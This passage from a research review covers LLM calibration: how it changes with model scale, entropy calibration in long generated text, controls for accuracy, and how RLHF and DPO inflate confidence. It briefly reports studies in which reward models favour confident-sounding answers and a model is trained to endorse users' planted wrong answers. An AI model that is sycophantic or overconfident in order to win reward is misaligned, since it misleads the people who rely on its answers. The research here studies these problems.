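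The models could make such judgements in a true-or-false format. For each BIG-bench question, Kadavath and colleagues asked them to label two answers, the correct one and a randomly chosen wrong one, as true or false. Calibration again improved with size. The largest model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Some of the trouble with "none of the above" therefore seems specific to that option.

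*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) also found that GPT-4 was better calibrated than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. GPT-3.5 got between 49% and 59% of the questions right overall, depending on the exam and the prompt, so its near-certainty was very little guide to whether an answer was right.

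Nori and colleagues suggest that calibration may improve with scale. Their comparison shows a large improvement between two generations of models, but not which change produced it, because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size and reports indicated that it had also trained on far more data.

### Recent comparisons

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly test post-trained models, and many use stated confidence. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven instruction-tuned models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The five models from the Qwen2.5 family gave these results:

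| Parameters | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 22.4% | 0.631 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 42.9% | 0.412 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 59.0% | 0.389 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 69.2% | 0.211 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 78.5% | 0.129 |

ECE fell steeply, with one small exception, but the larger models were no less confident. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests. Shen concludes that calibration improved because accuracy rose towards a nearly fixed level of confidence. This also explains why the 14-billion-parameter model, which appears very well calibrated on ARC, had more than five times the ECE on TruthfulQA, where it got fewer questions right.

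*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) found that the calibration advantage of larger models weakened markedly after controlling for accuracy. A small test in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models were worse calibrated than smaller ones at equal accuracy.

Other results are mixed even without that control. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), models graded answers and stated their confidence in the grades. Average ECE was 0.197 for models with 4 to 20 billion parameters and 0.142 for those with 70 to 120 billion. Larger models were consistently more accurate, but their calibration was not always better when confidence was measured in other ways.

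*Act or Escalate?* (2026) inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated a decision instead of acting. Within a single model family, calibration could shift in either direction as size increased. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by sampling and found no trend in calibration with capability among base models that answer directly.

*Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-4o were better calibrated than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and attributes the difference to scale. The comparison is weak evidence that scale improves calibration, because the models came from different developers and differed in much more than size.

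### Long generated text

A passage that runs to hundreds of tokens has no single right answer against which to check the model's confidence. Cao and colleagues therefore checked whether entropy matches log loss. In symbols, a model $\hat{p}$ is entropy calibrated if

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat{Y} \sim \hat{p}}\bigl[-\ln \hat{p}(\hat{Y})\bigr]}_{\text{entropy of its own text}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p^*}\bigl[-\ln \hat{p}(Y)\bigr]}_{\text{log loss on human text}},$$

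where $p^*$ is the distribution of text that people write. Both sides average minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a text. On the left the model wrote the text, and on the right a person did.

Suppose a model's loss on human text averages 2 nats per token, but the entropy of its predictions averages 3 nats per token when it generates its own text. The model is underconfident in the sense that it is more uncertain while writing than its loss on human text justifies, and its writing tends to become incoherent. If its entropy is lower than its loss, it is overconfident and tends to repeat itself.

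Cao and colleagues gave base models the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a solution to a programming problem, and let them continue. For stories and programs, the prompt also included the writing prompt or the problem. They used 5,000 examples of each type. The exponents of roughly −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code summarise four model families, and the newer families did better than the older ones:

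| Text | Model families | Fitted exponent | Growth in parameters for a tenfold cut in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia and stories | Llama 2, Pythia | About 0 | No amount |
| Wikipedia and stories | Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | About −0.13 | About 50 million times |
| Programs | Llama 2, Pythia | About −0.2 | About 100,000 times |
| Programs | Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | About −0.35 | About 700 times |

The last column extends the fitted lines far beyond any existing model, so it only illustrates how shallow their slopes are. Cao and colleagues speculate that the newer families improve faster because their developers added a late training stage with better and less varied data. The developers of three of the four families have not published enough detail to check this.

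The rare-event explanation for this slow progress can be worked out for single tokens. Suppose the $i$-th most common token has a probability proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, a pattern that word frequencies roughly follow. In a training text of $m$ tokens, the token of rank $i$ appears about $m/i^{\alpha}$ times, ignoring a constant. This is about once when $i$ is near $m^{1/\alpha}$, so the number of different tokens that appear exactly once grows in proportion to $m^{1/\alpha}$. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training text generates one of these tokens with probability

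$$P(\text{rare token}) \propto \frac{m^{1/\alpha}}{m} = m^{1/\alpha - 1}.$$

In the simplified model, once a language model generates a rare token, it draws every later token from a high-entropy distribution. Longer texts are more likely to already contain a rare token, so entropy per token rises with length at a rate proportional to the chance of generating one. Calibration error should therefore shrink with data as fast as that chance does.

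For programs, Cao and colleagues measured an $\alpha$ of 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33, so a thousand times as much data would cut the error to a tenth. For stories, $\alpha$ was 1.114, which gives the exponent of −0.10 behind the ten-billion-fold figure. For Wikipedia, $\alpha$ was 0.918, which gives a slightly positive exponent. The formula strictly applies only when $\alpha$ is above 1, so the Wikipedia result is best read as meaning that more data would hardly help.

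Real language models do much more than count tokens, so the argument applies to them only if the ideas and events in text are distributed like words. The predicted and fitted exponents are fairly close, but the comparison covers only three types of text. The theory also concerns the amount of data, whereas the fits concern the number of parameters, so their exponents should agree only if developers increase data and parameters in proportion.

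Yet instruction-tuned models write long, coherent answers. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning and sampling at a temperature below 1 both lower entropy and raise log loss on human text, which means the model gives less probability to some of what people write. The gap between entropy and log loss closes, but the model's output becomes less diverse.

The same temperature brought this gap to zero in models of different sizes, as one would expect if they all start with a similar error. Instruction tuning, by contrast, lowered entropy more in larger Qwen2.5 models and left the largest with too little, but this pattern did not hold in every model family.

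### Why short answers and long text can scale differently

On a multiple-choice question, the model reads text that someone else wrote and assigns probabilities to a few letters, so its errors can't build up as they do when it writes a long passage. A model can therefore be nearly calibrated at every step on human text and still accumulate errors when it continues its own.

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) tested single steps by having 45 open models, with 7 million to 72 billion parameters, predict the next token in recent web pages. They fitted a simple correction to the probability of each model's top token on half the pages and tested it on the other half. If the models had been badly calibrated, the correction should have lowered their log loss noticeably.

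The correction lowered the loss by at most 0.044%, and more flexible corrections to all the probabilities lowered it by less than 0.34%. The loss from miscalibration grows with the square of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so even a tiny reduction in loss can correspond to a noticeable gap. If the top token has a probability of about one half, a 0.044% reduction corresponds to a gap of about 2 percentage points. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that small reductions don't rule out larger errors that a better correction would have found.

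These results also showed no common trend with size. The gain from the simple correction shrank in the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.022% at half a billion parameters to 0.001% at 72 billion, but grew among the larger Pythia models, from 0.019% at 1 billion to 0.044% at 12 billion.

Small errors matter more in long text because there are more chances to make them. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of being a rare one that derails the model. A one-token answer then avoids derailment 99% of the time, but a 1,000-token passage almost never does. If a larger model halves the chance to 0.5%, more than 99% of such passages still contain a rare token. The chance has to fall to about 0.1% before a third of them contain none.

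The two kinds of test also compare confidence with different measures. Multiple-choice tests use accuracy, so a larger model can close the gap by getting more answers right while its confidence stays the same. Long-text tests compare the model's entropy with its log loss on human writing. A larger model predicts that writing better, which lowers its log loss, so the gap closes only if its entropy falls by more. For prose, the two fell by similar amounts, so the gap stayed about the same.

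Both the next-token and the long-text experiments include Qwen2.5 models, the largest of which has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest. From the smallest to the largest, the gap detectable with the simple correction in next-token predictions shrank from about 1.7 percentage points to 0.3, by the same rough conversion. Over the same range, an exponent of −0.13 implies that the entropy error in long prose fell by only about half.

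## Do larger models judge themselves better, or only make fewer mistakes?

A larger model can have a lower calibration error because it is better at judging its own answers, or simply because more of its answers are right. Suppose two models give every answer 90% confidence, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 85%. They express confidence identically, but their scores are far apart:

| Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
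|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Always 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 85% | Always 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.5 |

The second model's better ECE and Brier score come entirely from accuracy.

Real models vary their confidence, which weakens the effect. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* works out by how much. Suppose models A and B have the same spread of confidence on their right answers, with average $\mu_1$, and the same spread on their wrong answers, with average $\mu_0$. If both are overconfident in every bin and have accuracies $a_A$ and $a_B$, then

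$$\text{ECE}_A - \text{ECE}_B = (a_B - a_A)(1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0).$$

If two models both average 0.95 confidence on right answers and 0.85 on wrong ones, a 25-point gap in accuracy produces an ECE gap of 0.225, nearly as large as when confidence is constant. The effect is small only when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones very well.

### Confidence that hardly moves

The small models that Shen tested come close to the constant case, because their stated confidence stayed high at every size while their accuracy rose. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On TruthfulQA, this sum is 0.86 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which got 22% of the questions right, and 0.91 for the largest, which got 79% right.

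Shen also fitted a temperature to each model's stated confidence on each test. A model that lowered its confidence on harder questions would need about the same temperature on both tests, but these models needed very different ones. The best temperature for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was 0.97 on ARC-Challenge and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. The first leaves a stated 90% almost unchanged, and the second cuts it to 56%. For a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the temperatures were 3.24 and 57.8, which cut 90% to 66% and 51%.

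In 8 of the 22 combinations of model and test, the best temperature hit the search limit of 100. In those 8, the models were right less than half the time, and this form of temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above one half to below it. In the other 14, a single temperature for everything left an average ECE of 0.157, and one temperature per test left 0.155. Fitting a temperature to each model on each test reduced it to 0.072.

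### Comparing models at equal accuracy

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* proposes three ways to take accuracy out of the comparison:

- Keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Accuracy is then equal by construction. In the experiments, a median of 78% of the questions remained.
- Keep every question, but reweight the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. To bring 85% down to 60%, each right answer counts as 0.71 of an answer and each wrong one as 2.67.
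- Pool the two models' answers to each question, and have both models assess every answer in the pool. This also shows whether a model favours its own answers.

Reweighting gives the sensible verdict on the two models that always say 0.9, since both now have an ECE of 0.30.

The researchers compared a small and a large model from each of three families: Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models (20 and 120 billion). They also compared Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, and GPT-OSS models at high and low reasoning effort. The questions came from two factual sets, FreshQA and TriviaQA, and three reasoning sets: GPQA Diamond (expert-level science), the reasoning part of LiveBench, and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). They measured stated confidence, P(True) and sampling confidence, which they calculated from ten answers per question.

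Before controlling for accuracy, models with a larger lead in accuracy also tended to have a larger lead in calibration. The correlation between the accuracy gap and the gap in expected calibration error (ECE) was −0.67 across 40 combinations of model pair and dataset. Controlling for accuracy often reversed which model was better calibrated. Depending on the confidence measure and the type of control, this happened in up to 53% of comparisons between small and large models and up to 65% of those between thinking and non-thinking modes. Reversals were much more common when the accuracy gap exceeded 10 percentage points.

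Higher accuracy can account for most of an apparent improvement in calibration, as results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model show. On LiveBench, thinking raised the model's accuracy from 38.5% to 77% and cut the ECE of its stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.160. After reweighting, the ECE was 0.551 without thinking and 0.534 with it, so almost all of the improvement disappeared.

The researchers claim that raw scores mix the quality of a model's confidence with its accuracy, but they do not conclude that larger or thinking models are poorly calibrated. Many of the reversals also depended on which questions were sampled. Of 720 comparisons, 265 reversed, but only 122 of those stayed reversed in at least 95% of resamples of the questions.

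The MMLU-Pro results for two of the families show how varied the outcomes were:

| Models | Confidence | ECE, smaller model | ECE, larger model | ECE, larger model after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Stated | 0.448 | 0.230 | 0.436 |
| Qwen2.5 | P(True) | 0.327 | 0.192 | 0.306 |
| Qwen2.5 | Sampling | 0.136 | 0.063 | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.1 | Stated | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.402 |
| Llama 3.1 | P(True) | 0.256 | 0.260 | 0.432 |
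| Llama 3.1 | Sampling | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.158 |

Accounting for accuracy nearly eliminated the larger Qwen2.5 model's big lead in stated confidence. The larger Llama model kept more than half of its lead in stated confidence but fell well behind on P(True), even though the questions and answers were the same. So accuracy explains much of the apparent benefit of size, but not all of it, and the rest depends on how the researcher measures confidence.

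The GPT-OSS size comparison is harder to interpret because its reweighted scores in the published tables are identical to those from the reasoning-effort comparison, which used a different target accuracy for each size. The two sizes are therefore not compared at equal accuracy, so the exact reversal rates for size are somewhat uncertain.

The problem also arises when answers earn partial credit. The two Qwen2.5 models estimated what fraction of a prompt's constraints their response met and, in a second task, what fraction of test cases their program passed. The 72-billion-parameter model had the lower ECE on both tasks, by 0.058 and 0.080. After reweighting, the 7-billion-parameter model had the lower ECE on both, by 0.031 and 0.085.

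### When the control misleads

Reweighting has a serious weakness as a control because it can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose one model always gives a confidence of 0.60 and is right 60% of the time, and another always gives 0.85 and is right 85% of the time. Both have an ECE of 0. If we reweight the more accurate model's answers to 60% accuracy, its confidence stays at 0.85 and its ECE rises to 0.25, even though that confidence matched its actual accuracy.

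The weights also change which report earns the best score. With weights of 0.71 and 2.67, a model that is 85% sure of an answer minimises its expected Brier score by reporting

$$\frac{0.71 \times 0.85}{0.71 \times 0.85 + 2.67 \times 0.15} \approx 0.60.$$

The Brier score is no longer proper, because reporting the true probability no longer gives the best expected score. Weather and economic forecasting have a version of this problem. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that scoring forecasts only on cases picked by their outcome, such as days when a storm did hit, makes any proper score improper. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that merely sorting forecasts by outcome biases the evaluation. Keeping only the questions on which two models had the same outcome also selects cases by outcome.

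The control is therefore most informative about stated confidence, which often stays high whatever the accuracy. It is least informative where the larger model was already nearly calibrated, because reweighting would make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. This applies to the sampling rows of the table, where the larger models had ECEs of 0.063 and 0.050 before reweighting.

The same caution applies to the evidence that larger models are worse calibrated at equal accuracy. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* compares Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 12 billion and Phi-4 with 14 billion on science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. Confidence came from a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal state to estimate the chance that the model's answer is right. When the probes used the state after the answer, the Brier score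 on the full test set improved with model size, from 0.423 to 0.387 to 0.265, as accuracy rose from 37% to 53% to 68%.

The researchers then kept only the questions that all three models got right (780) or all three got wrong (656), which fixed accuracy at 54%. On these questions the Brier score got worse with each step up in size.

This is weak evidence about scale, because there are only three models and they come from different families, so they differ in more than size. As the researchers acknowledge, the selection probably favours questions that are either easy enough for every model or too hard for any of them. It also raises the smallest model's accuracy by 17 points and lowers the largest model's by 14. The researchers trained the probes on easy questions that the models nearly always got right. When they trained probes on versions of the models that they had deliberately made less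 certain, the trend with size disappeared, so it may reflect the probes more than the models.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Discrimination tests self-judgement more directly, because a model can't raise its AUROC just by being right more often at a fixed confidence. The models Shen tested did poorly on this measure. Those with fewer than 2 billion parameters had AUROCs close to chance, and the best result was 0.655, from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model got 89% of the ARC questions right, but its AUROC was 0.509, so its stated confidence was almost useless for finding the 11% it got wrong.

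Other results favour larger models. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) introduces a method that infers confidence from how a reasoning model hedges and checks its work. The method's AUROC rose from 0.77 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 0.84 for the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model. Stated confidence also generally separated correct from incorrect answers better in larger models. These models come from different developers, so differences in training may explain part of the trend.

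Researchers disagree about whether AUROC avoids the accuracy problem. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses AUROC because it is insensitive to average accuracy. That holds if only the proportions of right and wrong answers change, but a more capable model also makes different mistakes, and those that remain may be harder to spot. In the same paper's example, a model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question about the language, while one with some knowledge has to judge each answer.

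*System Switch* (2026) therefore compares AUROC only between models of similar accuracy. Five models that got between 54% and 60% of the questions right had AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.89, and the two most accurate models had the lowest AUROCs. Accuracy within one family ranged from 29% to 60%, so the researchers did not compare its models of different sizes.

Psychologists have long had to separate how well people do a task from how well they judge their own performance. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes a common measure that divides a person's sensitivity to their own errors by their ability at the task. Cacioli (2026) argues in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that this ratio doesn't work for open-ended questions, because it requires a choice between two options. Cacioli instead calculates how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears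 once the model's confidence is known.

Among four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this share ranged from 15% to 30% on TriviaQA. The most accurate model had the least informative token probabilities, and the least accurate had the most informative. But accuracy and informativeness were unrelated on a second set of questions, and four models are too few to establish a pattern. An earlier version of the paper reported a perfect inverse relation, which disappeared when Cacioli corrected the automatic scoring. The old scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers, often because the model put them in a longer sentence.

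In a broader study, *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models and ten ways of estimating confidence. ECE, Brier score and AUROC improved less with model size than in earlier studies, which they suggest often looked only at particular confidence measures, such as token probabilities. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, found that larger open models gave more correct answers but did not consistently hallucinate less.

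### Which comparison to use

For someone who relies on a model's answers, the cause of better calibration may not matter. A user who takes 90% confidence at face value expects 10 mistakes in 100 answers. Of the two models that always give 90% confidence, the weaker makes 40 and the stronger makes 15. The stronger model misleads the user less, even though it is no better at judging itself. The right way to choose a model for a known job is therefore to compare raw calibration on questions typical of that job.

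Other purposes call for other comparisons:

| Purpose | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Choosing a model for a known job | Raw ECE and Brier score on typical questions |
| Deciding which answers to pass to a person | AUROC, between models of similar accuracy |
| Checking whether a larger model is more confident in its mistakes | Confidence on questions that both models got wrong |
| Choosing a model to grade answers | Calibration on a shared pool of answers |

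The cause of the better calibration matters when the questions get harder. If the stronger model still assigns 0.9 confidence to answers that are right only 60% of the time, its ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.30, and the advantage of size is gone. A model that could judge its own answers would lower its confidence on these questions. The argument that capable agents become calibrated depends on this ability, because people will give more capable agents harder problems.

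A fairer test of self-judgment would give the larger model harder questions, chosen without looking at its answers, until it was right about as often as the smaller model is on easier ones. Neither model would then lose points for correctly expecting to do well.

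## What does training on human preferences do to calibration?

Log loss pushes a base model towards calibration, but preference training uses a different objective. The best-known evidence that this affects calibration is a pair of reliability diagrams in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Both plot accuracy against the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to the four answer letters on the same subset of MMLU questions. The post-trained model's points were much further from the diagonal than the base model's, which lay close to it.

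Lower ability probably doesn't explain the worse calibration, because the base and RLHF versions did about equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI gave them. But the report gives no details of the training method, so we can't tell from the diagrams which part of post-training made calibration worse.

### Six open models before and after post-training

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison on six open models. They gave MMLU questions to each base model, then to its instruction-tuned version with a similar plain-text prompt, and then to the tuned version in chat format, which adds markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the answer's letter.

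| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned, chat format | ECE if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 (30 billion) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

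On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. The chat format raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 2.7.

The last column shows the ECE of a hypothetical model that has the same accuracy as the tuned model in chat format but is 100% confident in every answer. Both Gemma models are about as miscalibrated as that, and the Qwen models are nearly so. The smaller Gemma model can slightly exceed the figure if it is underconfident in a few bins. In each family the larger tuned model has the lower ECE, but it is also more accurate. As a percentage of the last column, ECE is almost the same for the two Llama models, at 54% and 53%, and only slightly lower for the larger Qwen and Gemma models than for the smaller ones. As with the models in the previous section, most of the apparent benefit of size comes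 from accuracy.

This reading assumes that the scores cover only each model's top answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe scoring all four options, but their numbers don't fit that description. If all four were scored, a model that was always certain and right 58% of the time would have an ECE of 0.21, half of what they report for the smaller Gemma model.

The tuned models had gone through several kinds of post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate preference training. The Mistral study described earlier attributed the miscalibration to DPO. Results are less clear for Olmo 2, whose developers released a version from each stage. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the model's confidence in each TriviaQA answer as the average probability of its tokens. ECE was 0.163 after fine-tuning on example responses, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after a final stage of RLVR, so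 most of the error was present before preference training began. Part of the disagreement may come from how the two studies measured confidence. The Mistral study grouped sampled answers by meaning, whereas *BaseCal*'s token average also depends on how predictable the wording is.

### Answers in the assistant's turn

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues pointed out that a language model usually has no explicit way to tell its own text from text that someone else supplied. The chat format provides one, and it affects the model's confidence.

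Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the tuned models a question with an answer, placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn, and then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They measured confidence with P(True), a stated percentage, and a seven-step verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". On MMLU, average confidence was 16, 18 and 27 percentage points higher, respectively, when the answer was in the assistant's turn, and ECE was 10, 18 and 26 points higher. The effect also appeared on school maths, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without listed options. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the confidence differences on MMLU were 8, 11 and 22 points.

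The researchers call this an ownership bias. However, in the main experiment they placed each of the four options in the assistant's turn, one at a time, so three quarters of the model's "own" answers were wrong, and many were answers it would not have picked. The experiment therefore measured the effect of where an answer appears more than the effect of who wrote it. The prompt for a stated percentage also used different wording, with "your answer" for answers in the assistant's turn and "the answer" for the others.

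Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the models treat an answer in the assistant's turn as one they must have had good reason to give. That inference would be sensible if the model had produced the answer itself, since a model is more likely to produce answers to which it assigns high probability. Deference to the user would produce the opposite result.

Because exactly one of the four options is right, a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average totals ranged from 198% to 315% for answers in the assistant's turn, depending on how the researchers measured confidence, and from 135% to 243% for answers in the user's turn. Presenting a model's answer as the user's is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence, but much of it remains.

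### Rewards for sounding sure

RLHF could produce overconfidence through the reward model. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour responses that state high confidence. They used RewardBench, a collection of paired responses in which one is better than the other. To each response they added a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), and an instruction explaining the scale.

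When two copies of the same response differed only in their scores, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even if the response was the worse one in its original pair. When the better response had a low score and the worse response had a high one, the models preferred the worse response much more often than they did without scores. A DPO-trained model, whose own probabilities imply a reward, showed the same bias.

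A likely reason is that the data used to train reward models seldom contain confidence scores, so a reward model cannot learn to penalize high confidence in a wrong answer. If the reward rises with stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct, it is not a proper scoring rule, and a language model gets the highest reward by always reporting a confidence of 10.

Leng and colleagues also compared models before and after preference training. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the models' confidence scores varied before this training and clustered near the top of the scale afterward. The researchers then ran RLHF themselves on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Across six question sets, accuracy generally rose, but the ECE of stated confidence also rose and its AUROC fell.

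The reward model's bias toward high confidence scores can't have caused this directly, because the prompts in the standard training run did not ask for scores. The reward model may instead have rewarded assertive wording in general, and that assertiveness then carried over to the scores. Training with corrected rewards reduced the error, which supports the idea that rewards affect calibration but doesn't show how the bias spreads.

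People may also reward a model for agreeing with them when they are wrong, which can make it sycophantic. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether this harms calibration by using reinforcement learning to reward an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for endorsing planted wrong answers, with a bonus for confident language. On 1,000 MMLU questions, ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference well within chance variation (p = 0.38). A comparison with a model fine-tuned on correct trivia answers also found no significant difference (p = 0.41).

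Sahoo found no collapse, despite the paper's title, but the experiment doesn't show that sycophancy is harmless. Training was short, and the model had corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts before training began. Sahoo also describes the starting model both as raw pretrained weights and as instruction-tuned. If it was already instruction-tuned, the experiment measured only what sycophancy adds to the damage from ordinary post-training.

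### Preference collapse

Another explanation concerns the probabilities themselves. Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B. A model that reflected their preferences would divide its probability between the two answers in the ratio 70 to 30. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, describe a tendency for trained models to go further, which they call preference collapse. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer to question $x$ and $y_l$ the other one, the trained model $\pi$ typically satisfies

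$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x),$$

where the right-hand side is the share of people who prefer $y_w$. The model might put 95% of the probability on A, for example.

DPO training data often contain a single judgement for each pair of answers. If that judgement favours A, the loss keeps falling as the ratio of A's probability to B's grows, even if 30 out of 100 people would have preferred B, because the data don't include their judgements.

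Xiao and colleagues argue that preference collapse spreads to response pairs the model has not trained on, and then to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not it is right. The preference-trained models they tested had ECEs between 0.14 and 0.20, which fits this account. Avoiding collapse would still not guarantee calibration, because even if a model matched human preferences perfectly, its probabilities would reflect how many people like an answer, not how likely it is to be true.

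### Sharpening

Overconfidence can also arise when training works exactly as intended. RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, $\pi$ the trained one, $r(y)$ the reward for answer $y$, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\bigl[r(y)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

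The KL divergence is the average of $\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the trained model's answers. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. To find the best $\pi$, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

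The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the optimum is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then rescaled to sum to 1.

What this does to calibration depends on the reward. If every answer earns the same reward, the probabilities don't change. But suppose people tend to prefer answers that sound plausible, so that the reward follows the logarithm of the probability the starting model already gave, $r(y) = \ln \pi_0(y)$. Then

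$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1 + 1/\beta}.$$

With a penalty weight of 0.5, the exponent is 3. If the starting model gives one answer 0.7 and the only alternative 0.3, the trained model gives the first answer

$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3 + 0.3^3} = \frac{0.343}{0.370} \approx 0.93.$$

If the starting model was calibrated, the answer is still right 70% of the time, so the calibration gap has grown from 0 to 0.23. A weaker penalty makes the gap larger. The answer's probability would be 0.84 with a penalty weight of 1 and more than 0.999 with a weight of 0.1.

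The model becomes overconfident in this example because the reward only repeats information the model already had, so the same evidence in effect counts three times. A reward that added independent information about which answers are true could raise accuracy as well as confidence. Real rewards presumably repeat some old information and add some new, and real training doesn't reach the exact optimum, so the formula illustrates a mechanism but can't predict how overconfident a particular model will be.

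### Is the information lost or only distorted?

Sharpening of this kind is easy to reverse. Raising probabilities to the third power is the same as applying a temperature of one third, so a temperature of 3 would restore the original 0.7. If post-training mostly sharpens probabilities, the model retains the knowledge that made the base model calibrated.

The first evidence came from a quick experiment by Kadavath and colleagues on models that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The models looked badly miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. This was consistent with earlier tests of gender bias, in which RLHF models scored similarly to a base model at a lower temperature. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature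 could not correct.

Two methods from 2026 use the base model to calibrate the post-trained model. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) first compared the base and post-trained versions of a model layer by layer, converting each layer's internal state into probabilities for the answer letters. On questions where both versions chose the same answer, the probabilities at intermediate layers were nearly the same, and post-training had mainly inflated the final confidence. On questions where they chose different answers, the probabilities diverged sharply at one of the middle layers, so post-training had changed how the model reached its answer.

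Luo and colleagues then fitted a single temperature that brought the tuned model closer to the base model, without using any correct answers. This cut ECE from 10.8% to 2.9% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, from 16.7% to 2.4% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and from 23.8% to 5.2% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Fitting the temperature with the correct answers gave the Qwen model an ECE of 2.3%, only slightly lower.

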